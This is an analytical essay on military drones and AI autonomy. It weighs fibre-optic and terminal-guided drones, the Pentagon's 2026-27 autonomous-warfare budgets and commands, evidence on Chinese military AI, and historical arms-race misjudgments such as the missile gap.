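The main alternative to terminal guidance is a drone that trails a hair-thin glass fibre from a spool. Commands and video travel along the fibre, so there is no radio signal to jam. The lack of a signal also makes the drone hard to detect, according to the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones*. Russian forces were the first to use these drones widely. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, dates the first documented case to March 2024. The drones appeared in large numbers that August, after Ukraine's attack on the Kursk region, according to Sutea's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (2026). Fedorov conceded in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise* that Russia had developed them first and expanded production better.

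A fibre-optic drone requires less autonomy than one with terminal guidance, because the pilot keeps a live picture until impact and can turn the drone away if a civilian appears. It can also fly down a stairwell or through a tunnel, where a target lock made from outside would be useless. Molloy's interviewees described using these drones to search basements where soldiers used to be safe.

The fibre has costs of its own:

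- Range: in January 2026 these drones typically reached 15 to 25 kilometres. Molloy reports later cases of 40 to 50, and Russian efforts to reach 65.
- Weight: a longer fibre needs a heavier spool, which leaves less capacity for the warhead, as UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber Optic Drones Be Stopped?* notes.
- Price: Jajcay reported in 2025 that a drone with ten kilometres of fibre cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one of similar range.
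- Vulnerability: the fibre can catch on branches, and a passing car or animal can break it. The drone can't easily circle or double back. In the woods of Kursk, Russian pilots had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers brought the drones down with shotguns.

Ukraine also struggled to make enough good drones of this type. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) describes a crew that had to take defective drones back from the front, at some risk, and return with working ones. Soldiers still prized the type because it almost never loses its connection, which matters a great deal under heavy jamming. A Ukrainian captain in The Moscow Times' *A Revolution in Drone Warfare* (2026) expected these drones to become a decisive weapon but never to replace the whole arsenal.

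Over open ground within about 20 kilometres, a force can usually beat a jammer by using fibre-optic cable, without giving the drone any control over the attack. A claim that jamming makes AI necessary there fails because it assumes there is no good alternative, unless the force cannot get enough spools of fibre. In thick woodland or at much longer range, fibre is a poor substitute for AI. The AI module is also so light and cheap that a sensible buyer would probably want both it and fibre.

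### Other ways round a jammer

Some remedies for jamming keep the radio link. In 2023, FPV drones mostly used two frequencies, 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies spread between about 300 and 1,200 megahertz, and Molloy found that neither army's front line had enough jammers to cover the whole range. Newer radios also hop between frequencies many times during a flight. A relay drone, which hovers between the pilot and the attack drone and repeats the signal, helps the signal get past hills and over long distances. It is less useful against a jammer beside the target, because the jammer is much closer to the attack drone than the relay is.

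A force can also remove the jammer. One of Molloy's interviewees described sending one drone ahead of the rest to find and destroy the jamming station. For fixed targets, better satellite receivers may be enough. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers attribute the improved accuracy of Russia's bombs to modernised satellite navigation.

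The cheapest option may be a different weapon. Most of Jajcay's sorties were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit. Each sortie cost about $500, while a mortar shell cost less than $100 and could not be jammed. He could not recall any strike on a target beyond mortar range. Fewer than one mission in ten did something that only an FPV drone could do, so for most of the others the army did not need an FPV drone, whether or not it was AI-guided.

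### How much autonomy the evidence supports

The record supports giving drones terminal guidance against targets that a person has chosen. This guidance is close to necessary where jammers protect the target, fibre-optic drones can't reach it, and no gun or missile is available, which may have been true of Mex's tank. The record also supports autonomous navigation on long flights. Ukraine's long-range drones must cross a 60-kilometre-wide belt of jamming at the border, often on routes with more than 1,000 waypoints, and no pilot could rely on an unbroken radio link all the way.

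Neither function requires the drone to choose its target. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that Ukrainian pilots still fly their drones by hand until the last stretch, and that full autonomy is hardly desirable militarily, even if it is technically possible.

### The case for letting drones choose

The case for more autonomy is much stronger far behind the front. For example, 20 drones might patrol a road 200 kilometres inside enemy territory, looking for ammunition trucks. Nobody can say before take-off which trucks will be there, and no fibre-optic cable is long enough to reach the drones. If the enemy cuts every link, the drones must choose targets themselves or return without attacking. Even with a link, a few operators might not be able to watch 20 video feeds at once.

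All of these conditions matter. If the target is an oil refinery, planners can choose it weeks ahead and the drone only has to find its way there. If a link survives, an operator can confirm each truck, as the Hornet crews do. The Azov officer said his unit's drones used Starlink satellite terminals and other systems he would not name, at distances of up to 250 kilometres. The software could recognise and attack a target without an operator, which helped the unit launch several drones at once, but the unit's policy was that a person makes the decision. Russian-held areas still ran short of fuel, which is good evidence that Ukraine did not need independent target selection for that campaign.

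Other forces may have worse communication links than Ukraine, and Ukraine's could fail. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported in October that the disruptions threatened Ukraine's progress against jet-powered drones. Interceptors are one of the better candidates for autonomy because their targets are uncrewed aircraft, although they could still hit friendly aircraft.

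Russia has probably gone further already. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from April 2026, describes the V2U, a drone in which Ukrainian analysts found no equipment for communicating with an operator. It appears to select targets on its own, and Russia has kept using it despite civilian casualties. The V2U shows that a military can field such a weapon, but not that the weapon selects targets well or that Russia had no other way to hit them.

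There may also be a middle course. In a Ukrainian trial, a reconnaissance drone photographed a car and passed the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which then looked for that car. A person could approve the target from the photographs even if the attack drone had no link. The system was still being tested, and light rain sent the attack drone off course for about 20 minutes.

Critics object that officials use the need for terminal guidance to justify independent target selection. Fedorov's call for "every stage of autonomy" is open to this objection because it covers everything from steadying a drone's dive to letting the drone find and attack targets on its own. The philosopher Peter Asaro, of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, told The New York Times that the autonomous selection of targets is a moral line that nobody should cross. The objection does not depend on Asaro's moral view, because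 terminal guidance and target selection need different evidence. A high hit rate for terminal guidance shows that drones reach the targets people gave them, but it is no evidence that software can select the right targets.

The little evidence on that point is discouraging. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software on Ukrainian drones could tell a tank from a person but not a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one. Trucks raise the same difficulty. Suppose 400 trucks use a road and 20 of them are military (these figures are invented). Software that flags 95 per cent of the military trucks and 5 per cent of the civilian ones as targets would flag 19 of each. Half of its targets would be civilian, even though it classified 95 per cent of all the trucks correctly.

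The step from holding a target to choosing one is also technically small. Once a drone carries recognition software, requiring the operator's confirmation may be little more than a setting, and the Azov officer acknowledged that people "can be out of this loop". A ministry that cites jamming should therefore state whether it wants a drone that holds a target or one that chooses it. If it wants a drone that chooses, an auditor can ask how often crews lost every link before a target came into view, and how many of those targets could not have been attacked later.

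## The argument from numbers and cost

A few operators would struggle to watch 20 drones patrolling a road, and Hegseth wants US forces to have millions of drones. The argument for buying so many and making them autonomous has four premises.

1. A rival can field more ships, aircraft and missiles than the force can.
2. The force cannot make up the difference with its usual weapons, which cost too much and take too long to build.
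3. Large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems would make up the difference.
4. People cannot steer so many machines at once.

Conclusion: the force must have large numbers of cheap autonomous systems.

In the American version, the rival is usually China. Hegseth's favourite illustration is the battle of Agincourt in 1415, where an outnumbered English army used the longbow to beat armoured French troops. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he named his drone project after the battle. Agincourt is a fair illustration of the first three premises, but it doesn't support the fourth, because an archer operated every longbow.

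### What numbers and low prices buy

The engineer Frederick Lanchester gave the classic case for numbers in 1916. In his model, if every craft can fire at every enemy craft, a side's strength is the effectiveness of one craft multiplied by the square of the number of craft. A force of 400 drones would match 100 advanced aircraft if each drone were one-sixteenth as effective. If the craft meet one at a time, effectiveness is multiplied by the number of craft, not its square, so each drone would have to be a quarter as effective. In either case, drones without the range to reach the battle add nothing, which matters a great deal over the long distances of the Pacific.

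The argument from cost usually rests on the "cost exchange", a comparison of what each side spends when one side's weapon meets the other's. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) sets out a plan to buy 1,429 Patriot interceptors for the Army for $6.1 billion, or about $4.3 million each. If an enemy drone costs $50,000 (an invented figure) and uses up one interceptor, the defender spends about 85 times as much as the attacker. No defender could keep spending at that ratio for long against thousands of drones.

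But the comparison leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit. Firing the interceptor is clearly right if it saves a $100 million aircraft. The comparison also leaves out the drones that never arrive. If only one in ten gets through, as RUSI estimated for long-range strike drones in Ukraine, each drone that arrives costs the attacker $500,000. Defenders also have cheaper options than a Patriot or a drone of their own. Senate appropriators want to spend $500 million on passive defences against drones, a category that includes shelters and netting.

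### When large numbers need autonomy

The fourth premise depends more on the number of drones in the air at once than on the number in storage. Ukrainian pilots flew most of their country's millions of FPV drones by hand.

The US Army has a similar plan on a smaller scale. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that it intends to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. If the Army used them up steadily over that period, it would fly about 466 a day. If each pilot could manage ten flights a day, a number I invented for this estimate, the Army would need only 47 pilots. Even if it used up the whole stock in a month, it would need about 1,130 pilots on duty, which a large army can train. Cheap remote control would be enough for these drones, except that it lacks the help against jamming that terminal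 guidance provides.

The premise is much stronger when many craft must act at once. Attacking a fleet with 500 drones within ten minutes would take 500 pilots, each with a clear link to a drone. Software that flies the drones and keeps them from colliding would solve most of that problem. If each drone then needed 30 seconds of a person's attention every ten minutes, one person could supervise 20 drones, and 25 people could supervise all 500.

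This fails if all 20 drones find a target at once, because the last one would wait nearly ten minutes. Planners can avoid the queue when they know the targets beforehand. So large numbers of drones only create a need for machines that choose their own targets if many targets appear together, nobody could have picked them earlier, and they would be gone by the end of the wait. A ministry that only says it wants a million drones has not shown that these conditions hold.

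### How to follow the money

Officials often cite spending as a sign of need. In the United States, a weapon goes through six stages between the first budget document and the battlefield, and each stage supports a different conclusion.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show about need |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The department asks Congress for a sum | Officials want the system |
| Authorisation | Congress approves programmes and amounts in the annual defence act, but provides no money | Legislators outside the department accepted the case |
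| Appropriation | Congress provides the money by law | Legislators preferred this to other uses of the money |
| Obligation | The department commits the money by contract | A supplier has agreed to a price |
| Delivery | The forces receive the systems | The supplier can make them |
| Use | Units train or fight with them | The systems work, or don't, and units rely on them, or don't |

News reports often mix up the stages, and a headline about a "$50 billion drone programme" may describe money that nobody has provided. The later stages provide better evidence, mainly about how well a system performs. No stage can show that a cheaper system would have failed, so an auditor has to look elsewhere for evidence of that.

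Committee reports are worth reading because legislators sometimes give reasons in them. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reported that in 2026 Senate authorisers cut advance funding for a new battleship because it was "early to need". House appropriators used the same phrase about an Army combat vehicle. These are rare cases of people in government publicly rejecting the premise that the money is needed now.

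Delivery figures also need care. The Pentagon failed its ninth audit in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026), and does not expect a clean audit until 2028. An auditor should therefore ask headquarters what it sent and also ask units what they received.

### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defence, announced the Replicator initiative in August 2023. The department planned to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to offset China's advantage in numbers, and to spend about $1 billion over two years.

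By the end of that period, in August 2025, the forces had reportedly received hundreds of systems rather than thousands. Trials of drone boats had also gone badly. In a Navy test off California that Reuters reported that month, one boat stalled and another ran into it. The department then folded the effort into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as Replicator's replacement.

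Replicator got through the early funding stages but fell short at delivery. This is evidence against the premise on performance, at least for those systems and suppliers. It is weak evidence about the threat or the gap, since an army may still need something it fails to obtain.

The forces missed the August 2025 deadline for having thousands of systems, and nothing obviously went wrong. If they had needed the systems by then, something should have. Supporters can reasonably reply that the purpose was to deter a war that might come later, so the absence of a disaster proves little. But in saying so they concede that the date was a target for managers and wasn't based on any estimate of when the danger would arrive.

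### The drone contests of 2026

The department now makes companies compete for orders of small attack drones. In its Drone Dominance programme, military operators fly the drones, and the best performers win orders. The first round took place in February 2026 at Fort Benning in Georgia. Of the 25 companies invited, 11 qualified for orders, and the British company Skycutter came first.

The contest avoids the main faults of a vendor demonstration, but it ranks drones only against one another. It did not include mortar crews or guided missiles, which might have done the same tasks better or more cheaply. The results also do not show a need for autonomy, since people flew the drones.

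Luck may explain part of the winner's score, as with the best tool in DASH-3. A small company may also build a few dozen excellent drones by hand and then struggle to make 20,000.

The quantities are harder to explain than the rankings. The Army's plan is for 340,000 small drones, while DroneXL (2026) reports a target of 200,000 by 2027 for Drone Dominance and a separate Army plan for a million. These figures may differ because they cover different programmes and dates. An auditor would still want to know which military task each figure was derived from, because a figure derived from a task should change when, and only when, the task does.

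### The $54.6 billion request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal year 2027, far more than Replicator's budget. The request was about 242 times the group's 2026 funding of $225.9 million. Both amounts are from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a line-by-line list of research and development spending.

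Part of the increase comes from regrouping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, training and sustainment. The budget list supports this to some extent. In 2026 a neighbouring line held another $1 billion for uncrewed systems, and that line nearly disappears in 2027. Together, the two lines still increase about 44-fold. Other drone money may have moved as well, so the true increase is probably smaller.

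Much of the money would not buy attack drones, let alone autonomous ones. Oliverio gives this breakdown of $53.6 billion of the request:

- Uncrewed systems: $16.9 billion
- Defences against drones: $14.4 billion
- Contested logistics, meaning supply under enemy attack: $13.5 billion
- Collaborative autonomy: $4.5 billion
- Institutional systems and personnel: $4.3 billion

Collaborative autonomy, the item closest to the fourth premise, is 8 per cent of the $54.6 billion total. Anyone who quotes the full amount as the price of autonomous warfare is therefore also counting many supply systems and anti-drone guns.

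The request also shows why an auditor should not trust budget categories. The department put the entire sum under a heading for developing components and prototypes, although the official told Task & Purpose that the money would pay for buying and operating equipment. Anyone who searched only the procurement lists would have missed it. Oliverio treats the roughly $50 billion that Hegseth requested in October as separate from the $53.6 billion, but the official list suggests they are almost certainly the same money, so adding them would count it twice.

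Steven Whitney, the general who presented the request with the Pentagon's acting comptroller, justified it to DefenseScoop as "a capability that's necessary, that we've seen in the battlefields". He pointed to Ukraine, where drones fight other drones cheaply and in large numbers. This is decent evidence of a threat, and it best supports the money for defences, but it does not explain why the sum should be $54 billion rather than $10 billion. DefenseScoop also found officials "tight-lipped" about what the Group had achieved since 2025.

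Officials changed how much they wanted to spend and how they grouped the spending. Nothing suggests that the danger from drones grew 242-fold, or even 44-fold, in a year. A very large request is good evidence of enthusiasm, but a department could make the same request because it had a desperate need or because it saw a chance to get a lot of money.

The testing budget makes the second possibility harder to dismiss. In the same list, the account for operational test and evaluation falls from $336 million to $112 million. Some of this drop may also be regrouping, because a line for test science and technology would more than double to $3.8 billion. But if the independent test office does lose two-thirds of its funds, the department will know less about whether its new drones work just as it starts buying hundreds of thousands of them.

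### A bill that may never pass

Nearly all of the Group's money depended on a separate bill. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) explains that the department requested $1.1 trillion for 2027 through the regular budget and $350 billion in mandatory funding. The $350 billion was to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Only $1 billion of the Group's $54.6 billion was in the regular request, and the other 98 per cent was in the reconciliation part.

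Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defence spending, objected to this method when Air Force officials used it. He said he would "put your priority needs either in the base budget or in the supplemental". His objection clearly applies here, because if the forces must have these drones, it seems odd to make them depend on the part of the budget least likely to pass.

The department had two answers. First, Congress had provided about $152 billion for defence by the same route in 2025, so the gamble was not foolish. Second, Jules Hurst, then the acting comptroller, said the mandatory request was for one-time increases. The second answer is weak for drones that explode on their targets, because a force has to replace the ones it uses and the ones it stores go out of date, as buyers of drones with 2023 radios discovered.

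By November 2026 the gamble had mostly failed. The House Republicans' plan included only $60 billion for defence, and the House adopted it by two votes. According to *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026), the Senate did not vote before the midterm elections. Donald Trump demanded the full $350 billion again on 12 November. A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen". Democrats take control of Congress in January.

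The Group would get much less from the regular budget. The House and Senate armed services committees and the House appropriators all backed the $1 billion that the department had requested in that budget. Senate appropriators went further and moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into their regular bill, though that sum covers all purposes, not just the Group. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion for the Group. If that is on top of the $1 billion, the Group would get about $4 billion, or 7 per cent of the original request.

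So legislators in both chambers accepted that the Group should have some money, but not on the scale requested. The Senate committee called the Group's drone work "necessary". Senate authorisers also proposed limiting the Group's funds, along with Hegseth's travel budget, until the department delivers reports that Congress had already ordered. An auditor should welcome that condition, because outsiders lack reports more than anything else.

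What officials would give up for the drones is better evidence of their beliefs than the size of the request. According to *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026), Emil Michael indicated in June that if the bill failed, the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone money. Making those cuts would show that the department values the drones more than something else it wanted, but so far Michael has only indicated that it would consider them. Meanwhile, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) quotes the top enlisted leader of the Air Force telling a military support group, "We need the entire budget," and adds that some Pentagon officials were reportedly already working with Congress on a smaller one.

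### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new headquarters for drones, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September 2026. It is to have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", which would let it buy equipment as well as direct operations. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the new command. Members of the Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed a four-star command for robot warfare in June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

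The project's leaders set out a timetable in a memorandum of 30 November. They plan to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December, send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command requires legislation, but they wrote that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass it. The start-up money was also supposed to come from the reconciliation bill, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*.

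Creating a command shows more commitment than requesting money, because it gives officers careers in the field and is awkward to undo, but it is not much better as evidence of need. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which specifies the solution, whereas the Joint Chiefs' list of operational problems leaves it open. Staff at a drone headquarters also have little reason to look for alternatives to drones. Future claims that the forces need more drones will also come from an organisation whose budget depends on drones.

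The need to adapt is still a good argument for the command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports Hegseth's speech, in which he said that Ukraine's lesson is "not that one type of drone wins wars" but that a force must be able to adapt. He wants operators and engineers to work together so that designs change quickly. The war in Ukraine supports him, since both armies kept changing their radios, fibres and software. But the same lesson is a reason to pay for factories, spare parts and frequent small orders instead of buying millions of one design. An auditor could check in 2027 whether the command's contracts follow that pattern.

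### When the budget is too small

The US Navy's record is a reason not to treat low spending as proof that a need is false. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) is the public version of a classified audit completed in March 2025. The auditors interviewed more than 200 officials and visited the squadrons and research centres that work most with uncrewed craft. They concluded that the Navy risked failing to meet the fleet's "urgent needs" unless its leaders acted quickly.

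The auditors found that robotic craft had to compete for money with traditional ships, submarines and aircraft carriers, and got little of it. Priorities also changed as senior leaders came and went. In 2021 the Navy published a plan to organise its work around capabilities instead of types of vessel, but four years later it had not made the change.

The 2027 request fits this picture. In the Congressional Research Service's figures, the department asked for $67 billion for selected shipbuilding and maritime programmes. Uncrewed surface and undersea vessels account for about $1 billion of that, or 1.5 per cent, which is less than the price of the one frigate in the same request. (The Autonomous Warfare Group might also buy craft for the Navy, so the real share could be higher.)

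An organisation can fail to pay for something it needs when its offices budget separately. Suppose a new sensor costs $90 million to develop and would be worth $40 million to each of the three Navy offices in charge of robotic ships, submarines and aircraft. The total gain would be $120 million, so the Navy should develop it. But no single office will spend $90 million to gain $40 million, so if each budgets alone, none will request the sensor. GAO describes this kind of problem when it warns that a focus on individual platforms can obscure how much the Navy needs a shared technology.

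GAO is independent of the Navy, so its acceptance of the need is stronger evidence than a speech by Hegseth. The support is still limited, because GAO examined how the Navy sets requirements, runs experiments and manages the work, and took the need for a mixed fleet largely from the Navy's own strategy documents. It did not compare robotic craft with alternatives such as more missiles on existing ships. Its fieldwork also ended before the Navy put its robotic programmes under a single executive in 2025.

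Alternatively, the budget may be small because naval officers had tried the craft and were not impressed. The Navy has worked on robotic systems for decades but has had limited success turning research into programmes. Its two largest efforts, a big surface vessel and a very large submarine drone, both ran into trouble. GAO blames the Navy's habit of fixing every requirement at the start, which seems plausible, but immature technology could have led to the same results.

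The Navy's experiments could help distinguish the two explanations. If crews who had used a robotic craft wanted more of them and the budget office refused, the low spending reflects how the Navy divides its money. If the crews were glad to send the craft back, the Navy was probably right not to buy it.

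## The argument from rival powers

The race argument is that rivals are adopting military AI, that whoever adopts it first will gain a decisive advantage, and that delay is therefore unacceptable. For example, an official can argue for a robotic ship that crews dislike on the grounds that China is building one. This is a claim of strategic need, because it can be made without naming a unit that is failing today. It is harder to check than a claim about jammed drones because most of the evidence concerns another country's forces.

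The step about being first usually gets the least scrutiny. Britain was the first country to use tanks, in 1916, but in 1940 Germany defeated France with fewer tanks than the French and British had, largely because it organised them better. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but could not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe. An early lead decides a conflict only if it makes a big difference in battle and the country ahead uses it before rivals catch up.

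How much a delay matters also depends on its length. Suppose the newest American models are 12 months ahead of the best that Chinese forces can get, and that testing the American models for military use takes three months (both figures are invented). Testing cuts the lead in deployed models to nine months, or leaves it at 12 if Chinese forces spend as long testing theirs. Someone who calls the three-month delay unacceptable has to name something a force could do with a 12-month lead but not with a nine-month one.

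### Being behind, staying ahead and avoiding surprise

People who make the race argument may mean "we are behind", "we must keep our lead" or "we must not be surprised". To show that a force is behind, they have to compare what the two sides can do now at the same task, such as finding a ship in bad weather. To show that it must keep its lead, they need evidence that the lead exists, that it is shrinking, and that losing it would be harmful. A warning about surprise concerns developments nobody can see yet, so the relevant evidence is how often intelligence agencies have missed such developments and how much harm a surprise would do.

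Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum contradicts the claim that the US military is behind its adversaries in adopting AI. In it, the Department of War tells the military to "build on its lead over our adversaries". Hegseth attributes the lead to American computing power, models, entrepreneurs and capital markets, and to data from two decades of operations "that no other military can replicate". If he is right about the data, that part of the lead can't disappear in a month, or even in several years. A sceptic might answer that data from Iraq and Afghanistan would be little help against the Chinese navy. If so, the lead is less secure, but also smaller than Hegseth says.

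AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, also thinks American AI companies have to stay ahead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In the same interview, he guessed that China was "many years behind" in making its own chips. The US Commerce Department had just made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other countries. Export controls are an alternative to faster adoption, because a country can keep its lead by slowing its rival. Anyone who says that the forces must adopt AI faster to stay ahead should explain why such controls would not be enough.

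### What Chinese doctrine aims for

Chinese leaders describe the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, as three stages. Mechanisation gave the forces modern machinery, "informatisation" connects them through networks and data, and "intelligentisation" adds AI and other new technologies. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that the PLA is now working on the last two stages. It wants to collect huge amounts of data and analyse them with AI, so that officers can decide faster and strike more precisely.

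Two ideas about fighting explain the interest of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) in AI. In "system destruction warfare", the PLA would paralyse an enemy by hitting its communications, sensors and command posts instead of destroying its forces one by one. In "multi-domain precision warfare", which the Pentagon regards as China's "core operational concept", AI would help to find the enemy's weak points.

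The US Department of Defense's annual report on China, published in December 2025, said that China expected to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. This is good evidence of intent, and it supports the premise on timing better than Hegseth's 30 days do. But the aim covers all of China's armed forces, including ships, missiles and landing craft, and a large amount of AI may be neither necessary nor sufficient to meet it.

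### What the PLA is buying

Purchases are better evidence than stated aims because they cost money. Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They translated the requests with a language model, then read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese originals.

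Chinese units asked for software to predict unrest from news and social media, to make and detect fake videos, and to recognise people by their faces or the way they walk. One wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many wanted help finding American ships and submarines, or countering American satellites.

This is strong evidence that the PLA is trying hard to adopt AI, and it makes the threat premise much more credible than Hegseth's unexplained phrase about "AI-enabled adversaries". It is weaker evidence of what Chinese forces will have. None of the requests was for a major weapon, and most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. Public notices also leave out secret programmes, which may well include the most important ones, so the true effort could be larger.

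A request does not mean that anybody supplied the product. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. The analysts identified 1,560 winning organisations, an average of fewer than two notices each. That pattern fits wide experimentation better than mass production, though the count doesn't measure the size of the contracts. Suppliers don't always tell the truth either. In February 2026 the PLA banned a 266-person IT company for a year for falsifying its bid, an offence that QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) calls common enough in Chinese military procurement.

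The PLA also buys commercial language models, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Reuters reviewed tenders and patents and found that organisations linked to the PLA wanted and used Huawei's chips (Taipei Times, October 2025). Reuters could not verify all the tenders, and the Chinese defence ministry did not answer its questions about AI.

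### What Chinese forces can do with it

There is much less evidence of fielded capability. China displayed underwater drones, robotic ground vehicles and autonomous combat aircraft at a parade in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A parade is weaker evidence than even a vendor's demonstration, because the equipment only has to pass the spectators. Most public accounts of Chinese exercises come from state media, which seldom report failures. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so there is no recent combat record to check.

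For about a decade, the newspapers of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) have complained of "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to make up for such weaknesses. But an officer who cannot judge a situation will also struggle to spot a bad recommendation, so the software may work worst for the officers who need it most. Even if the PLA does need the software for this reason, a force with better officers may not.

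Other doubts concern the technology. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and warfare and found that defence experts worried about poor data, weak networks and whether commanders could trust the systems. Some of these writers may have been seeking funding, since in any country it helps to say that one's own side is behind. Their worries may also be partly out of date, since by 2026 Probasco and colleagues considered China's AI world-class overall and its language models competitive with American ones.

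The record strongly supports the claim that China wants military AI, and supports the claim that China is making many small purchases of it. It does not show that Chinese forces can already do something with AI that American forces cannot match.

Even if China is proven to have a capability, the United States does not automatically need the same one. To counter software that finds ships, Probasco and colleagues recommend deception, resilience and ways to defeat Chinese sensors, not all of which require AI. They also argue that China's quick purchases should encourage the United States to reform its own buying and experiment faster. That advice is reasonable, but it does not show that any particular system is necessary.

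### The missile gap

The best-known case of a mistaken race began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. US intelligence agencies soon estimated that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. The agencies had few photographs of launch sites, so they based their estimates largely on what Soviet factories could produce. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged them by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

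In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from Corona, a spy satellite that could photograph far more of the Soviet Union than aircraft had. US intelligence agencies still took a year to correct their estimate of the Soviet missile force. In June 1961 they put it at 50 to 100 launchers, and in September, with more photographs, they cut this to between 10 and 25. The real number was probably four. The United States already had dozens, so the missile gap was in its favour.

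In the original estimate, a capacity to build missiles was mistaken for a decision to build them. Reading 9,000 Chinese requests for bids as 9,000 working systems is a similar mistake.

The United States did not reverse the purchases when better evidence arrived, and it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union planned. But he defended the original decision, saying that a lack of information had forced it on him. As with Rendulic in Finnmark, that may clear McNamara of blame, but the country still bought missiles it did not need.

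AI makes this sort of correction harder. Analysts can count missile launchers in satellite images, but the images don't show whether a drone's software waits for an operator's approval. Procurement notices are the closest substitute, and the ones Probasco and colleagues collected are no longer online.

### A bomb that came early

Intelligence agencies also underestimate rivals. On 20 September 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks before, on 29 August.

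The case supports those who say "we must not be surprised". A country that had counted on having until 1953 would have been badly wrong. But the United States learned of the test within weeks, because an Air Force plane on a monitoring flight picked up radioactive dust on 3 September. The monitoring flights did more to guard against this surprise than a larger stock of American bombs could have.

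A fear of surprise can justify buying something even if the danger is unlikely, in the way that people insure a house that probably won't burn down. Let *p* be the chance of the surprise, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of that loss that the purchase would prevent, and *C* the cost. The purchase is worthwhile if:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

If the loss is $100 billion and a $1 billion programme would prevent half of it, the programme pays for itself when the chance of that loss is above 2 per cent. This is a serious argument, and saying only that the danger is improbable does not answer it. But a large enough *L* justifies almost anything. An auditor should therefore compare programmes, including spending on intelligence, by how much loss each prevents per dollar. The auditor should also count the harm that the new system could cause, for example by firing at a friendly aircraft.

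### When racing makes sense

Even a correct estimate of a rival can lead to a bad result, because the rival is making estimates too. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel less safe and arm in turn, which leaves all of them poorer and no safer.

Suppose the United States and China each choose between using only tested systems under human control and racing to field new ones as fast as possible. In this table, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value for the United States, and the second is its value for China. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

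| | China limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States limits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. If these numbers are right and the two countries choose only once, an official who wants to race is correct.

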